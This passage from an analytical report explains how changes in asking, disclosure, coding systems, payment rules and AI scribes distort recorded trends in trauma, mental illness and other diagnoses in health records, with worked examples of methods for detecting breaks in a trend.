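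The true rate of childhood physical abuse is unlikely to have doubled between the two audits, because the patients were adults and many of them would have grown up in the same decades. Differences in who came to the centres could explain some of the rise, but the main cause was probably a change in how often staff asked about abuse, patients disclosed it, or staff recorded it.

The computerised assessment form had a section on abuse and neglect, which staff often skipped. The rates recorded at the initial assessment differed greatly depending on whether they completed it:

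| Recorded at initial assessment | Section completed (69 files) | Section blank (84 files) | Form not used (97 files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood sexual abuse | 42.0% | 10.7% | 19.6% |
| Childhood physical abuse | 50.7% | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Childhood emotional abuse | 46.4% | 3.6% | 16.5% |
| Childhood emotional neglect | 30.4% | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| Adult sexual assault | 17.4% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| Adult physical assault | 21.7% | 10.7% | 5.2% |

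Nine of the 84 patients with a blank section had childhood sexual abuse noted elsewhere in the same assessment, so a program that read only that section would miss them. The difference in recorded abuse between completed and blank sections probably exaggerates the effect of asking, because some clinicians may have filled in the section only after a patient mentioned abuse.

Whether staff asked about abuse depended on the patient's sex and diagnosis. They left the section blank for 63% of men and 46% of women, and male clinicians skipped it more often than female clinicians (69% versus 46%). When patient and clinician were both women, 63% of initial assessments recorded some abuse or neglect, compared with 26% when both were men. Men may also be less likely than women to report abuse unless asked. On the New Zealand ward, five of the eight men staff asked reported childhood sexual abuse, compared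 with one of the 24 they did not ask. If staff began asking everyone, the recorded difference between the sexes could narrow even if the real difference stayed the same.

Initial assessments recorded abuse or neglect for 54.6% of patients with major depression but only 23.4% of those with psychotic disorders. Sampson and Read attribute this gap to clinicians' reluctance to ask patients with psychosis about abuse, since other research finds childhood abuse at least as common among them as among other psychiatric patients. A model trained on these files could learn that a trauma history makes psychosis less likely. The 88.9% rate for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is misleading in the opposite direction, because clinicians must identify a trauma to make that diagnosis properly.

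### Why the cause of the Auckland rise is unclear

Sampson and Read could not separate the effect of the training from growing general awareness of abuse or from staff changes. They had no similar district without the policy for comparison. Women made up 62% of the clinicians who did the initial assessments, up from 44.5% in 1997, and psychiatrists made up 75%, up from 54%.

In the later audit, female clinicians recorded abuse or neglect in 52.3% of initial assessments and male clinicians in 35.9%. By a rough estimate from those rates, having more women on the staff would add only about three percentage points. The extra psychiatrists probably added little, since a clinician's profession made no difference in either audit.

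Wider use of the form probably mattered more. In 1997, staff used a form with an abuse section for only 26 of the 200 patients and completed the section for 20, or 10% of the sample. In the later audit, they completed it for 28%. If asking explained the whole difference in recorded abuse between files with and without a completed section, this increase would account for about 5 points of the 12-point rise in recorded childhood sexual abuse and about 7 points of the 19-point rise for physical abuse. The completion rate alone would have misled an analyst, because it fell from 77% to 45% of the forms used while staff used the form for far more patients.

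Some of the rise might have happened without the policy. Read, Harper and colleagues describe a New York clinic where the share of patients with recorded physical or sexual abuse rose from 40% to 50.5% between 1996 and 2008, with no new policy or training.

### Comparing records with direct questions

Nine of the 21 studies that Read, Harper and colleagues reviewed compared patients' files with what researchers or clinicians found by asking directly. Only 28% of the cases found by asking were in the files. This is an estimate of *s*, the share of true cases that reach the record. The largest gaps were for neglect, as they were in an Irish study from 2015 that gave 129 patients a standard questionnaire on childhood trauma:

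| Type | Share of known cases found in files (review) | Irish patients, by questionnaire | Irish patients, by file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional abuse | 44% | 40% | 25% |
| Physical abuse | 33% | 28% | 20% |
| Sexual abuse | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| Emotional neglect | 17% | 62% | 13% |
| Physical neglect | 10% | 48% | 5% |

Overall, 77% of the Irish patients reported at least one type, but only 38% had one in their files. In the review, more recent studies found a larger share of known sexual abuse in the files (a correlation of 0.68 with year of publication). The studies covered different services, so the trend is weak evidence about any one of them, but it suggests that *s* has been rising for decades. In 1987, *The Failure of Routine Assessment to Detect Histories of Assault* reported that only 9% of the assaults 100 inpatients had described in research interviews were mentioned in their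 charts.

Direct questions miss cases too. Read and Fraser cite a hospital whose admission procedure included questions about abuse. Of the patients who later reported sexual abuse in a confidential questionnaire, only 56% had disclosed it at admission, though staff may not have asked every patient. In *The Relevance of Childhood Sexual Abuse to Adult Psychiatric Inpatient Care*, 44% of inpatients who told researchers about serious childhood sexual abuse had never told anyone before, including their therapists. That figure leaves out people who also hid it from the researchers. A survey used to check a trend in the records can also miss abuse that people don't disclose, and if people become more open with interviewers, the survey will show a false rise as well.

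False reports appear to be a smaller problem. Read and Fraser cite research that found no link between psychosis and false allegations, and other work in which psychiatric patients tended to underreport abuse. For trauma, false entries (*f*) are probably rare as long as clinicians record what patients tell them.

Recent audits of patients with psychosis show how much the result depends on what the auditors read. Neill and Read checked one assessment form for each of 400 London patients, most of whom had a psychotic disorder, and found adverse experiences recorded for 13%. They found clear evidence that staff had asked about such experiences in only 1% of records, but they read in full only the files that mentioned one. Davison, Sopp and Bennetts (2025), in *How Often, where and by whom are Adverse Experiences Recorded*, searched the notes and letters of 48 patients at another English service,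 which treats people with a first episode of psychosis, and found at least one of 22 search terms in 64.6%.

Davison and colleagues suggest that such specialist services may record adversity more often, but much of the gap could come from the wider search. They did not read the records in full, so some matches for "trauma", by far the most common term, could have come from phrases such as "no history of trauma". In 90% of the records with a match, the first match was in the clinical notes, so an analyst who used only forms would miss many of these entries. Language models can extract trauma histories from notes, but only those that clinicians wrote down. If the two audits were joined into a series, recorded adversity would appear to rise fivefold between 2018 and 2024.

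A high overall rate can also hide poor recording of the most sensitive events. In *Recorded Rates of Trauma‐Exposure in a Retrospective Epidemiologically Complete First‐Episode Psychosis Cohort*, Redmond, Gaynor and colleagues (2024) checked the intake assessments of 133 Irish patients against a list of 14 kinds of event and found at least one recorded for 73.7%. The most common was the loss of someone close. Unwanted sexual contact before age 16 was recorded for only 6.8%, below the rates found in general population surveys.

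### Stigma and willingness to tell

Changes in public attitudes could affect how much patients disclose, but attitudes have not moved in the same direction for every condition. *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018* (Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues, 2021) found less rejection of people with depression by 2018, but no similar improvement for other disorders. *Changes in mental illness stigma over 30 years* (Schomerus, Schindler and colleagues, 2022) used four German surveys from 1990 to 2020 that asked people how willing they would be to have contact with someone with depression or schizophrenia. Willingness rose in two of seven situations for depression and fell in six of seven for schizophrenia. The Australian review *Beyond awareness* describes falling stigma around depression and little change for schizophrenia. *Time trends in public stigma* (Schomerus,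 2025) reports that attitudes towards people with substance use disorders have hardly improved across countries.

Attitudes to mental illness in England improved between 2008 and 2019, during the national campaign Time to Change (which ended in 2021), and have since partly reversed. *One year later* (Ronaldson and Henderson, 2026) reports that several measures had worsened by 2023 and that knowledge and attitudes worsened again in 2024. Willingness to interact with people described as having depression or schizophrenia was stable that year. The mental health charity Mind (2025) reports that the share of people comfortable with mental health services in their community fell from 70% in 2015 to 63%. Falling stigma is therefore a less plausible explanation for a rise in English records after 2019 than for an earlier rise.

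These surveys measure public attitudes toward people with mental illness. They do not measure whether a patient will tell a doctor about abuse, so at most they suggest whether disclosure may have risen or fallen.

GPs, too, often keep concerns about a child out of the coded record to protect confidentiality and their relationship with the family, as Woodman, Freemantle and colleagues (2012) note in *Variation in Recorded Child Maltreatment Concerns in UK Primary Care Records*. They may instead write free text, scan a letter or put the concern in a parent's file. A study based on codes misses these entries, so it will show a false rise if GPs become more willing to use the codes.

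### Putting limits on a gradual change

A new form has a start date, so an analyst can compare records from before and after it. But attitudes change slowly, partly because younger generations replace older ones, as Pescosolido and colleagues found. The resulting trend in the records can look the same as a gradual rise in illness.

Woodman and colleagues found that codes for concerns about child maltreatment rose by 10.8% a year across 448 UK practices between 1995 and 2010, a 4.7-fold increase overall. A model with a break in 2005, after a new payment scheme for GPs, fitted no better than a smooth curve. Surveys and referrals to social services suggested that maltreatment itself was stable, so Woodman and colleagues think GPs were recognizing or coding it more. Codes that referred directly to maltreatment or to children in care rose by 7.5% a year, compared with 11.8% for vaguer codes such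 as "child is cause for concern". This difference would fit a continuing reluctance to use explicit labels, but other explanations are possible.

A gradual change and a sudden one can occur in the same series. Vogt, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in US Emergency Department Use After Sexual Assault, 2006-2019*, found that visits coded as sexual assault rose from 3,607 to 55,296 a year. This 15-fold rise has three parts:

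- 2006 to 2014: × 2.8
- 2014 to 2016, when hospitals switched to ICD-10: × 4.7
- 2016 to 2019: × 1.2

The rise is still more than threefold when the middle period is left out, while assaults reported to the police rose by 7% under an older definition and 23% under a wider one. Greater willingness to seek care could explain part of the difference, as could changes in how doctors coded. Vogt and colleagues mention the #MeToo movement as a possible influence. The movement gained wide attention in October 2017, but the yearly count was almost flat from 2017 to 2019, so even a well-known, clearly dated social event may not cause a visible break in the trend.

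When there is no break to test, an analyst can still calculate how much of a rise disclosure could explain. Suppose a clinic asks everyone, its staff write down every answer, and nobody reports a trauma that did not happen. Let *d* be the share of patients with a history who tell when asked. Recorded prevalence is then *p·d*, and the true change between two years is

p₂/p₁ = (R₂/R₁) × (d₁/d₂)

Since *d* cannot exceed 1, the change has a lower limit. If 56% of patients with a history disclosed it in the first year, as in the study that compared admission interviews with a confidential questionnaire, and disclosure did not fall afterwards, the limits are:

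| Recorded prevalence | True change if everyone now tells | True change if disclosure is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 30% | × 0.84 | × 1.5 |
| 20% → 40% | × 1.12 | × 2 |

Disclosure alone could explain the rise to 30%, but not the rise to 40%, which would require true prevalence to have grown by at least 12%. If clinicians also changed how they asked or what they wrote down, the same formula works with *s* in place of *d*, but the range is wider, and for child maltreatment it is too wide to be useful. GPs coded a concern for 0.8% of children in 2010, while surveys suggested that about 4% of UK children were maltreated each year. Recording could therefore have grown another fivefold with no change in maltreatment. Only outside evidence, such as surveys, can narrow the range.

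Childhood trauma allows a further check because adults cannot acquire a new history of it. An analyst can compare adults born in the same years who joined the service in 2010 with those who joined in 2020, counting only what staff recorded in each person's first few months. If recorded childhood abuse is more common in the later group, the likely causes are a change in recording or in who comes to the service. If referral patterns were stable, recording is the more likely cause, and the size of the increase gives a rough idea of how much recording might have inflated a trend in adult trauma at the same service.

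The upper limits in the table, × 1.5 and × 2, hold only if disclosure did not fall. Where stigma has worsened, as it has for schizophrenia in Germany, patients may disclose less, and the true rise may be larger than the recorded one. If disclosure fell from 56% to 45%, a recorded rise from 20% to 30%, which is an increase of 50%, would mean that true prevalence had grown by 87%.

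## Finding changes in codes, forms and payment rules

A change in codes, forms or payment rules usually has a recorded start date, unlike a shift in stigma. An analyst can collect these dates before looking at the trend.

### A dated list of changes

Each entry in the list needs a date, the clinics or hospitals it applied to, and its expected effect on the record. National bodies publish new code versions and the rules for using them. Psychiatric manuals redefine disorders, and payment contracts show which diagnoses bring in money or create extra duties. Software teams keep logs of changes to forms and drop-down menus. The list should also include the day a clinic switched on an AI scribe.

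The list should also show when practices joined or left the database and when the analyst extracted the data, because staff can add or correct diagnoses later. In *Temporal Variability in Diagnosis Code Distributions Across Extraction Time Points*, Lee, Kumagai and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes by extracting the diagnoses for 2022 from a Japanese database in October of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

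Choi, Corredor-Waldron and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Trends in Emergency Department Visits Tell Us*, compiled a list of this kind for US emergency visits by 10- to 19-year-olds. Some of its entries are:

| Date | Change | Expected effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Medicare, the public insurance for older people, pays more for cases with a secondary diagnosis of mental illness, and other insurers tend to follow Medicare | More secondary diagnoses |
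| 2012 | Insurers must cover recommended depression screening in full | More patients who arrive with a diagnosis of depression |
| 2013 | The psychiatric manual DSM-5 adds disorders to the depression group and lets clinicians diagnose social anxiety disorder in minors | More depression and anxiety |
| October 2015 | Hospitals switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 | More anxiety and self-harm codes |
| October 2016 | New instructions tell coders to add suicidal ideation as a second diagnosis | More suicidal ideation |

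For almost every year from 2007 to 2016, Choi and colleagues found a change that could have had a significant effect. Nearly any break in a trend will therefore fall close to one of these changes, so a matching date is weak evidence. Testing a more specific prediction gives better evidence. If the 2007 payment change mattered, secondary diagnoses of mental illness should have risen faster than primary ones. Between 2006 and 2021, secondary diagnoses rose by 44% and primary ones by 30%. This is only modest support, because later instructions to code more conditions per visit would have the same effect.

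Payment rules can push a recorded rate up or down. In *Data-driven discovery of changes in clinical code usage over time*, Rockenschaub, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) cite research that found a sharp rise in coded type 2 diabetes after a UK scheme began paying general practitioners (GPs) for managing chronic diseases in 2004. They also warn that better coding of type 2 diabetes can make type 1 seem rarer, because fewer type 2 patients are miscoded as type 1. For depression, the scheme requires GPs to carry out reviews, which discourages the diagnosis.

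### The US switch to ICD-10

US hospitals and clinics replaced ICD-9 with ICD-10 on 1 October 2015. The number of available codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486, and only 5% of the old codes had a one-to-one match. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, covering at least 18 million people each month. In October 2015, the first month after the switch, 99.8% of diagnoses already used the new codes.

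Researchers and insurers rarely work with tens of thousands of separate codes. They use software that sorts the codes into categories, and Ellis and colleagues ran three such systems on the same claims:

| Grouping system | Categories | Categories that jumped or fell by 20% or more at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization chapters | 19 | 0 |
| Federal categories for adjusting payments to insurers | 127 | 20 (16%) |
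| Federal categories used in research and quality measurement | 282 | 46 (16%) |

Recorded heart attacks rose by 132% under the payment categories but hardly changed under the research categories. The payment categories had just added a type of heart attack that the research categories already included.

Diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92% in the payment categories, while diabetes without complications fell by 19%. ICD-10 has single codes that link a complication to diabetes, so patients moved from the second category to the first. The first gained about 25 people per 10,000 and the second lost about 22, so the two changes nearly cancel out. Adding up neighbouring categories is a quick way to detect such relabelling.

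The switch also had delayed effects. Clinicians rarely used some of the new codes until 2017, and almost one in ten categories in the two detailed systems had a large change in slope after October 2015. An analyst who corrected only for the initial jump could mistake the slow adoption of new codes for a rise in illness. Data can also go missing around a switch. In the emergency database that Choi and colleagues used, the last quarter of 2015 had about half the usual number of visits with a mental health diagnosis.

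*Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compared rates for eight mental health categories in the year before and the year after the switch to ICD-10-CM, in ten health systems with more than 8 million members. Rates for seven categories, including depression and anxiety, were steady or changed gradually. The monthly rate for the eighth, psychosis other than schizophrenia, fell from 48 to 33 per 100,000 members.

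The probable cause was the record software's search box, which suggests a code when a clinician types a term. At one health system with a large fall, 31 terms had led to the ICD-9 code for unspecified psychosis, including 11 that contained "confusion" and five that contained "dementia". After the switch, the terms with "confusion" or "dementia" led to other codes, such as disorientation, or to none. At the system with the smallest fall, 13 of the 14 terms already contained "psychosis" before the switch.

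The fall was largest among people aged 65 and over, which fits this explanation. Stewart and colleagues did not read patients' charts, but their earlier work found that many ICD-9 diagnoses of psychosis, especially in older adults, were not supported by clear psychotic symptoms. The new figure may therefore be more accurate, with fewer false entries (a lower *f*).

Choi and colleagues, by contrast, found a large rise in anxiety diagnoses among teenagers in emergency departments at the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10. Part of the rise may come from their definition of anxiety, which includes post-traumatic stress disorder under ICD-10 but not under ICD-9. An analyst who needs data from both sides of the switch should first check that the two code lists cover the same disorders.

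### Self-harm after cause and injury became one code

Under ICD-9, a deliberate overdose of benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) needed two codes, 969.4 for the poisoning and E950.3 for the self-harm. If nobody added the second code, the record showed a poisoning with no stated intent. ICD-10 combines the two in a single code, such as T42.4X2 for a deliberate benzodiazepine overdose or T42.4X4 for one of undetermined intent. Coders can still leave the intent open, but they now have to choose a code for that.

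Stewart, Crawford and Simon (2016), in *Changes in Coding of Suicide Attempts or Self-Harm*, tracked these codes in ten health systems from April 2014 to March 2016. Recorded self-inflicted injuries and poisonings rose abruptly at the switch, by about half according to Choi and colleagues, and the pattern was similar across the systems. Recorded cases of undetermined intent fell overall, but this change varied much more between systems. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the changes were almost certainly due to coding, which is hard to dispute because they coincided so closely with the switch.

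The break is harder to correct in teenagers. *Impact of the transition from ICD9-CM to ICD10-CM* (2026) reports that recorded self-harm at ages 12 to 17 in nine health systems jumped by 38.5 per 100,000 at the switch, and that the monthly trend steepened by 6.5 per 100,000. After 15 months, the steeper trend would have added about 97 per 100,000, two and a half times the initial jump, so subtracting only the jump would leave most of the change in the data. Slow adoption of the new codes could have caused the steeper trend, but so could a real rise in self-harm.

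Some datasets shifted towards unintentional injury rather than self-harm. *Interrupted time series design*, a study of injury hospitalizations in Kentucky, found an immediate rise of about 3 percentage points in the share coded as unintentional. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* found that this share rose by 1.1 points among young adults in 12 states, while the share coded as assault fell by 1.0 point. Analysts have to estimate the size and direction of the break from their own data, because a correction factor from another setting could distort the trend further.

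Coders are usually right when they record self-harm under ICD-10. *Multi-site medical record review for validation of intentional self-harm coding* found that doctors' notes supported at least 90% of the self-harm codes in emergency billing records, compared with 83% for ICD-9 codes in earlier studies of adolescents. False entries are therefore unlikely to explain most of the jump. More likely, coders recorded more of the true cases (a higher *s*). The review can't confirm this because it started from coded cases, so it couldn't count the self-harm that coders missed.

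One way to compare data across the switch is to keep ambiguous cases separate. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care*, a 2026 plan for a prediction model, puts certain ICD-9 injuries and poisonings that have no cause code in their own category, "possibly related to self-harm". A rise in definite self-harm with a matching fall in this category would suggest relabelling.

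Codes for physical abuse of children also changed. Apfeld, Crichton and colleagues point out in *Identification of physical abuse-related hospitalizations in young children* that ICD-10 distinguishes suspected from confirmed abuse. A count of confirmed cases after 2015 should not be added to an earlier series that combined the two.

### Anxiety in UK general practice

Even when the coding system stays the same, doctors can change which of its codes they prefer. Archer, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in the recording of anxiety in UK primary care*, analysed the records of 2.57 million adults at 176 practices from 2003 to 2018. They counted a new episode when a patient had a code for anxiety and no code of the same kind in the previous 12 months. New episodes per 1,000 people a year were:

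| Codes counted | 2003 | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, such as "anxiety states" | 13.2 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
| Symptoms, such as "anxiousness" | 6.2 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 14.7 |
| Either | 17.8 | 18.3 | 21.6 | 28.5 |

From 2003 to 2008, recorded anxiety diagnoses fell by 23%, recorded anxiety symptoms rose by 55%, and the two combined hardly changed. GPs were probably replacing diagnosis codes with symptom codes. After 2008, diagnoses and symptoms each rose by about half, so a shift from one to the other can't explain the increase. Either more patients came to GPs with anxiety, or GPs began to code anxiety that they had previously left in free text or recorded as depression.

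Narrower code lists show different trends. Between 2003 and 2018, panic codes fell by 58%, while codes for mixed anxiety and depression rose by 29%.

Archer and colleagues also interviewed 15 GPs about how they chose codes. Many preferred symptom codes because a diagnosis could stigmatise patients or encourage them to see themselves as ill. They tended to save diagnosis codes for severe or long-lasting anxiety, and some linked the diagnosis to a decision to prescribe medication. Others were less deliberate, including one GP who described the choice as "whatever comes up first, that's a code for anxiety, that'll do". If other doctors choose this way, a software update that reorders the list of codes could change the recorded rate of a disorder.

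Some GPs also mentioned the payment scheme, which has covered depression since 2006. One had become "rather cautious about labels" because a code for depression led to reprimands if the follow-up work was late. Earlier research found that GPs used more symptom codes for depression after 2006. For anxiety, by contrast, the rise in symptom codes slowed after 2007. The interviews are weak evidence about the years before 2008, because they took place in 2018 and 2019 with a small group of volunteers.

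The timing can't identify the cause either. Archer and colleagues estimate that diagnoses stopped falling in 2008 (95% confidence interval 2006 to 2011). Within those years, the UK changed its payments for depression, expanded access to psychological therapy, went through a recession and issued new guidance on anxiety.

Differences between age groups are more informative. New anxiety diagnoses among people under 25 rose from 11.8 to 24.4 per 1,000 between 2013 and 2018, whereas among people aged 85 and over they were lower in 2018 than in 2003. A general change in how GPs code anxiety should have affected every age group. GPs may have changed their coding only for young patients, but a real increase in young people seeking help seems at least as likely.

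Differences in code lists also make published studies hard to compare. An earlier UK study by Walters and colleagues found 5.8 new episodes of anxiety symptoms per 1,000 people in 2008, compared with 9.6 in the study by Archer and colleagues. Archer and colleagues suggest that the extra codes on their list may explain the gap, but those codes made up only 11% of the symptom records. Without them the rate would still be about 8.5, so other differences in method must matter more. An analyst who combined the two studies into one series would create a false rise.

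### Finding changes that nobody wrote down

A dated list is never complete, so the analyst should also search the data for breaks. Rockenschaub and colleagues searched for breaks in cardiovascular disease data from 2001 to 2015 in two English databases, one covering 400 general practices and the other hospital admissions.

They first divided the data by month. For each month they calculated the joint distribution, which is the share of patients with each possible combination of characteristics. The general practice data had 640 possible combinations, based on four age groups, two sexes, five levels of deprivation, and the presence or absence of each of four diseases. A joint distribution can reveal changes that separate totals hide, such as a disease becoming more common in one age group and less common in another.

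The next step was to measure how far apart each pair of months was, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of patients with a given combination in the two months, and let *m* be the average of *p* and *q*. Adding up over all combinations gives

D = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m)

and the distance is the square root of D. It is 0 if the two months have identical distributions and 1 if they have no combination in common.

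Suppose that 1% of patients have a single disease on record in one month and 2.2% in another. The average across the two months is 1.6% of patients with the disease on record and 98.4% without it on record.

- First month: 0.010 × log₂(0.010/0.016) + 0.990 × log₂(0.990/0.984) = 0.0019
- Second month: 0.022 × log₂(0.022/0.016) + 0.978 × log₂(0.978/0.984) = 0.0015
- D = (0.0019 + 0.0015) / 2 = 0.0017
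- Distance = √0.0017 = 0.041

The measure is more sensitive to changes in the recorded prevalence of rare conditions. For a common condition, recorded prevalence would have to rise from 51% to about 56% to produce the same distance.

In the general practice data, the average distance from one month to the next was about 0.0015 between 2001 and 2007. Rockenschaub and colleagues compare this with a rise from 1% to 2.2%, but that rise gives a D of about 0.0015 before the square root is taken. A distance of 0.0015 corresponds to a rise from 1% to about 1.04%, which is far more plausible for a single month.

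The last step turns the distances into a map. A technique called multidimensional scaling places each month as a point in three-dimensional space, so that the gaps between points match the distances as closely as possible. The axes have no meaning of their own. If the records change gradually, the points form a smooth path, and if they change suddenly, there is a gap in it. When Rockenschaub and colleagues saw a gap or a bend, they repeated the analysis for one variable at a time to find the source, and then looked for a cause in coding guidance and other documents. They found:

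| Date | Data | Change | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | General practice | Recorded heart failure and stroke each rise gradually by 62% | Unclear: ageing, better coding or changes in care |
| 2008 | General practice | Coronary heart disease begins to fall | None found |
| From March 2011 | General practice | The mix of richer and poorer patients shifts | Practices leave the database, possibly after changing software |
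| March 2010 | Hospitals | Acute heart attack codes drop | Stricter coding guidance issued in February |
| April 2012 | Hospitals | Acute heart attacks rise from 8.0% to 10.9% of cardiovascular codes | New national coding standards |
| April 2014 | Hospitals | Angina falls from 10.2% to 8.4% of cardiovascular codes | New national coding standards |

The explanation for the 2010 break is the strongest because the guidance covered the code whose use dropped. Under that guidance, hospitals were to use a different code when a heart attack patient moved to another hospital trust, so that the same heart attack would not count twice. For 2012 and 2014, the main evidence is that the breaks coincided with new standards and the start of the financial year.

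The 2012 rise in the acute heart attack code was also too large to come only from a swap with the code for repeat heart attacks. The acute code rose by 2.9 percentage points that month, while the repeat code fell by 0.9. These figures are shares of all cardiovascular codes, so a fall in the use of any other code would also raise them.

The 2004 payment scheme only slightly changed the trend in recorded prevalence in general practice. Recorded prevalence was rising before the scheme and kept rising afterwards, so a change on the dated list can have little effect.

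*EHRtemporalVariability*, which describes free software for the same method, reports breaks in a survey of 3.25 million US hospital discharges. One coincided with the yearly ICD-9 update in October 2007, and another came in 2008, when the survey's coding of age changed. The October 2007 break remained after the codes were grouped into broader categories, so grouping does not always remove a break. Developers can also use these distances to monitor a deployed model's inputs.

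### Patterns shared by many codes

When hundreds of unrelated diseases change at once, the cause is probably the record system, though a change in a single disease may be medical. Ta and Weng (2019), in *Detecting Systemic Data Quality Issues in Electronic Health Records*, applied this idea to the records of 5.4 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre. They calculated the share of patients with each condition on record in each year from 1985 to 2017. They then rescaled the results to compare only the shapes of the trends, and used an algorithm to sort the conditions into 20 groups with similar shapes.

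Only one group stayed level for a long period, from 1989 to 2013, and it contained 3.47% of the conditions. The two largest groups stayed close to zero until about 2014 and then rose sharply. More than 90% of their entries came from ICD-10. Recorded type 2 diabetes and asthma fell almost to zero over the same period, which makes sense only if the patients had been moved to new codes.

Another three groups dipped between 1992 and 1995. The number of outpatient visits dipped too, which suggests that the centre had lost some outpatient data or cut back its services.

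Yearly figures can't show exactly when such changes happened. Ta and Weng place the switch to ICD-10 in 2014, while *Columbia Open Health Data, clinical concept prevalence and co-occurrence* dates the medical centre's formal changeover to 2015.

Breaks are also common outside diagnosis codes. For the Oxford doctoral thesis *Data quality in health research*, Quan (2022) plotted measures such as the daily number of missing values in each field for eight sets of hospital records from 1986 to 2019. More than 2,000 volunteers looked at 7,959 graphs and marked every sudden change. Of these, 5,526 showed different time series and 2,433 were repeats on a smaller scale.

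The volunteers found 4,477 breaks in the 1,842 daily series alone. Nearly every field and nearly every year had at least one. *Health record hiccups* (Quan, Lacey and colleagues, 2023) reports that two thirds of the full set of 5,526 series had a break. These counts overstate the number of separate events, because a single software change can show up in dozens of series. In 2011, for example, when the hospitals changed computer systems, almost every field in the inpatient, outpatient and emergency records had a break.

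Some of the breaks would have seriously misled a researcher. Recorded inpatient admissions jumped in 2008, when the hospitals began counting dialysis patients who came in for the day, and dropped in 2012, when they stopped. Measured levels of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, fell in 2009 because the laboratory changed its test, so patients admitted with infections in 2012 could have seemed less ill than those admitted in 2008.

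Software was much worse than people at finding these breaks. The volunteers found 80% of the breaks that an experienced data scientist had marked, but the best automated method that Quan tested found 37% of the breaks that the volunteers had marked. For a study with a few dozen variables, plotting each one by month and looking at the graphs is a sensible first check.

### Sudden breaks and slow drift

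These methods can all show when a break happened, but not whether it came from recording practice or from the patients. At the end of 2010, a hospital in Valencia had a sudden fall in discharges recorded as "healing or improvement", which looked like a coding change. *Temporal variability analysis reveals biases in electronic health records* traces the fall to the hospital's move to a new site, after which it admitted patients in poorer health.

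To find the cause of a break in a trend, an analyst can compare sites and age groups and examine the software, as Stewart and colleagues did for psychosis. If the break appears only at hospitals with a certain software setting, it probably comes from the software.

Slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden change. If recorded prevalence rose from 1% to 2.2% in a single month, the distance would be 0.041, more than 25 times the usual monthly movement in the English general practice data. If the same rise took 15 years, each monthly step would be about 0.0002, far below the usual movement. The first and last months would still be far apart on the map, but the path between them would be smooth, with no gap, and an ageing population could produce the same path.

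## Accounting for notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe is harder to put on a dated list of recording changes than a new code or form, because clinicians in the same clinic start using one on different days and then use it for only some patients.

### From speech to signed note

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how Abridge, a US product, works. The clinician records the visit on a phone or computer. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model turns that into a note with the usual headings (history, examination, and assessment and plan). The model also draws on earlier notes and existing diagnoses in the patient's record. A second model looks for statements that the transcript doesn't support and corrects or removes them. The clinician then edits and signs the note, and billing staff work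 from the signed version.

An AI scribe can change the record in several ways. The software may transcribe a drug's name incorrectly. The language model may leave out a symptom, or include one that a busy clinician would not have written down. It may carry over an old diagnosis from an earlier note. A fuller note can also justify a higher billing code.

Use of AI scribes has spread quickly. In the US academic health network that Aslim and colleagues studied, 56% of physicians used the scribe within a month of getting access, and nearly all had used it within 14 months. *Beyond human ears* describes a health system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in 2.5 million visits over 14 months. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* covers a scribe that clinicians had used 2.3 million times. But a recorded visit does not always produce an AI-written note.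 Physicians in the US academic network kept the AI note in only 29% of sessions, and when they did, they left 83% of its text unchanged.

### More billing per visit

Most of the large studies measure billing, because health systems want to know whether scribes pay for themselves. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. The study compared the change in billing among adopters with the change among other physicians over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). It measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points that US payers assign to each service to set its price.

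| Outcome | Change with a scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RVUs per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Visits per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |
| RVUs per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Share of claims that insurers denied | No difference | |

UCSF reports that weekly RVUs rose 5.8% and weekly visits rose 2.8%, so roughly half of the extra billing came from more visits and half from more RVUs per visit. Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for visit length, so longer visits should not explain the increase in RVUs per visit. They could not tell whether physicians provided more services, coded the same services more accurately or exaggerated them.

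The steady denial rate does little to settle this, because insurers usually judge a claim by its documentation, and a scribe could make the documentation more convincing whether or not the visit was more complex. An accompanying editorial, quoted in Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, nevertheless took the steady rate as evidence that scribes do not compromise "billing integrity".

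*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, 2026) used the same design at five US academic health systems. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025 with 6,772 who did not. Clinicians with access spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week and brought in an estimated $167 more a month. That is about $79 per extra visit, roughly the price of a routine visit under Medicare, so the extra visits alone could explain most of the added revenue. The two studies are not independent, because 552 of the 1,809 clinicians with access came from UCSF.

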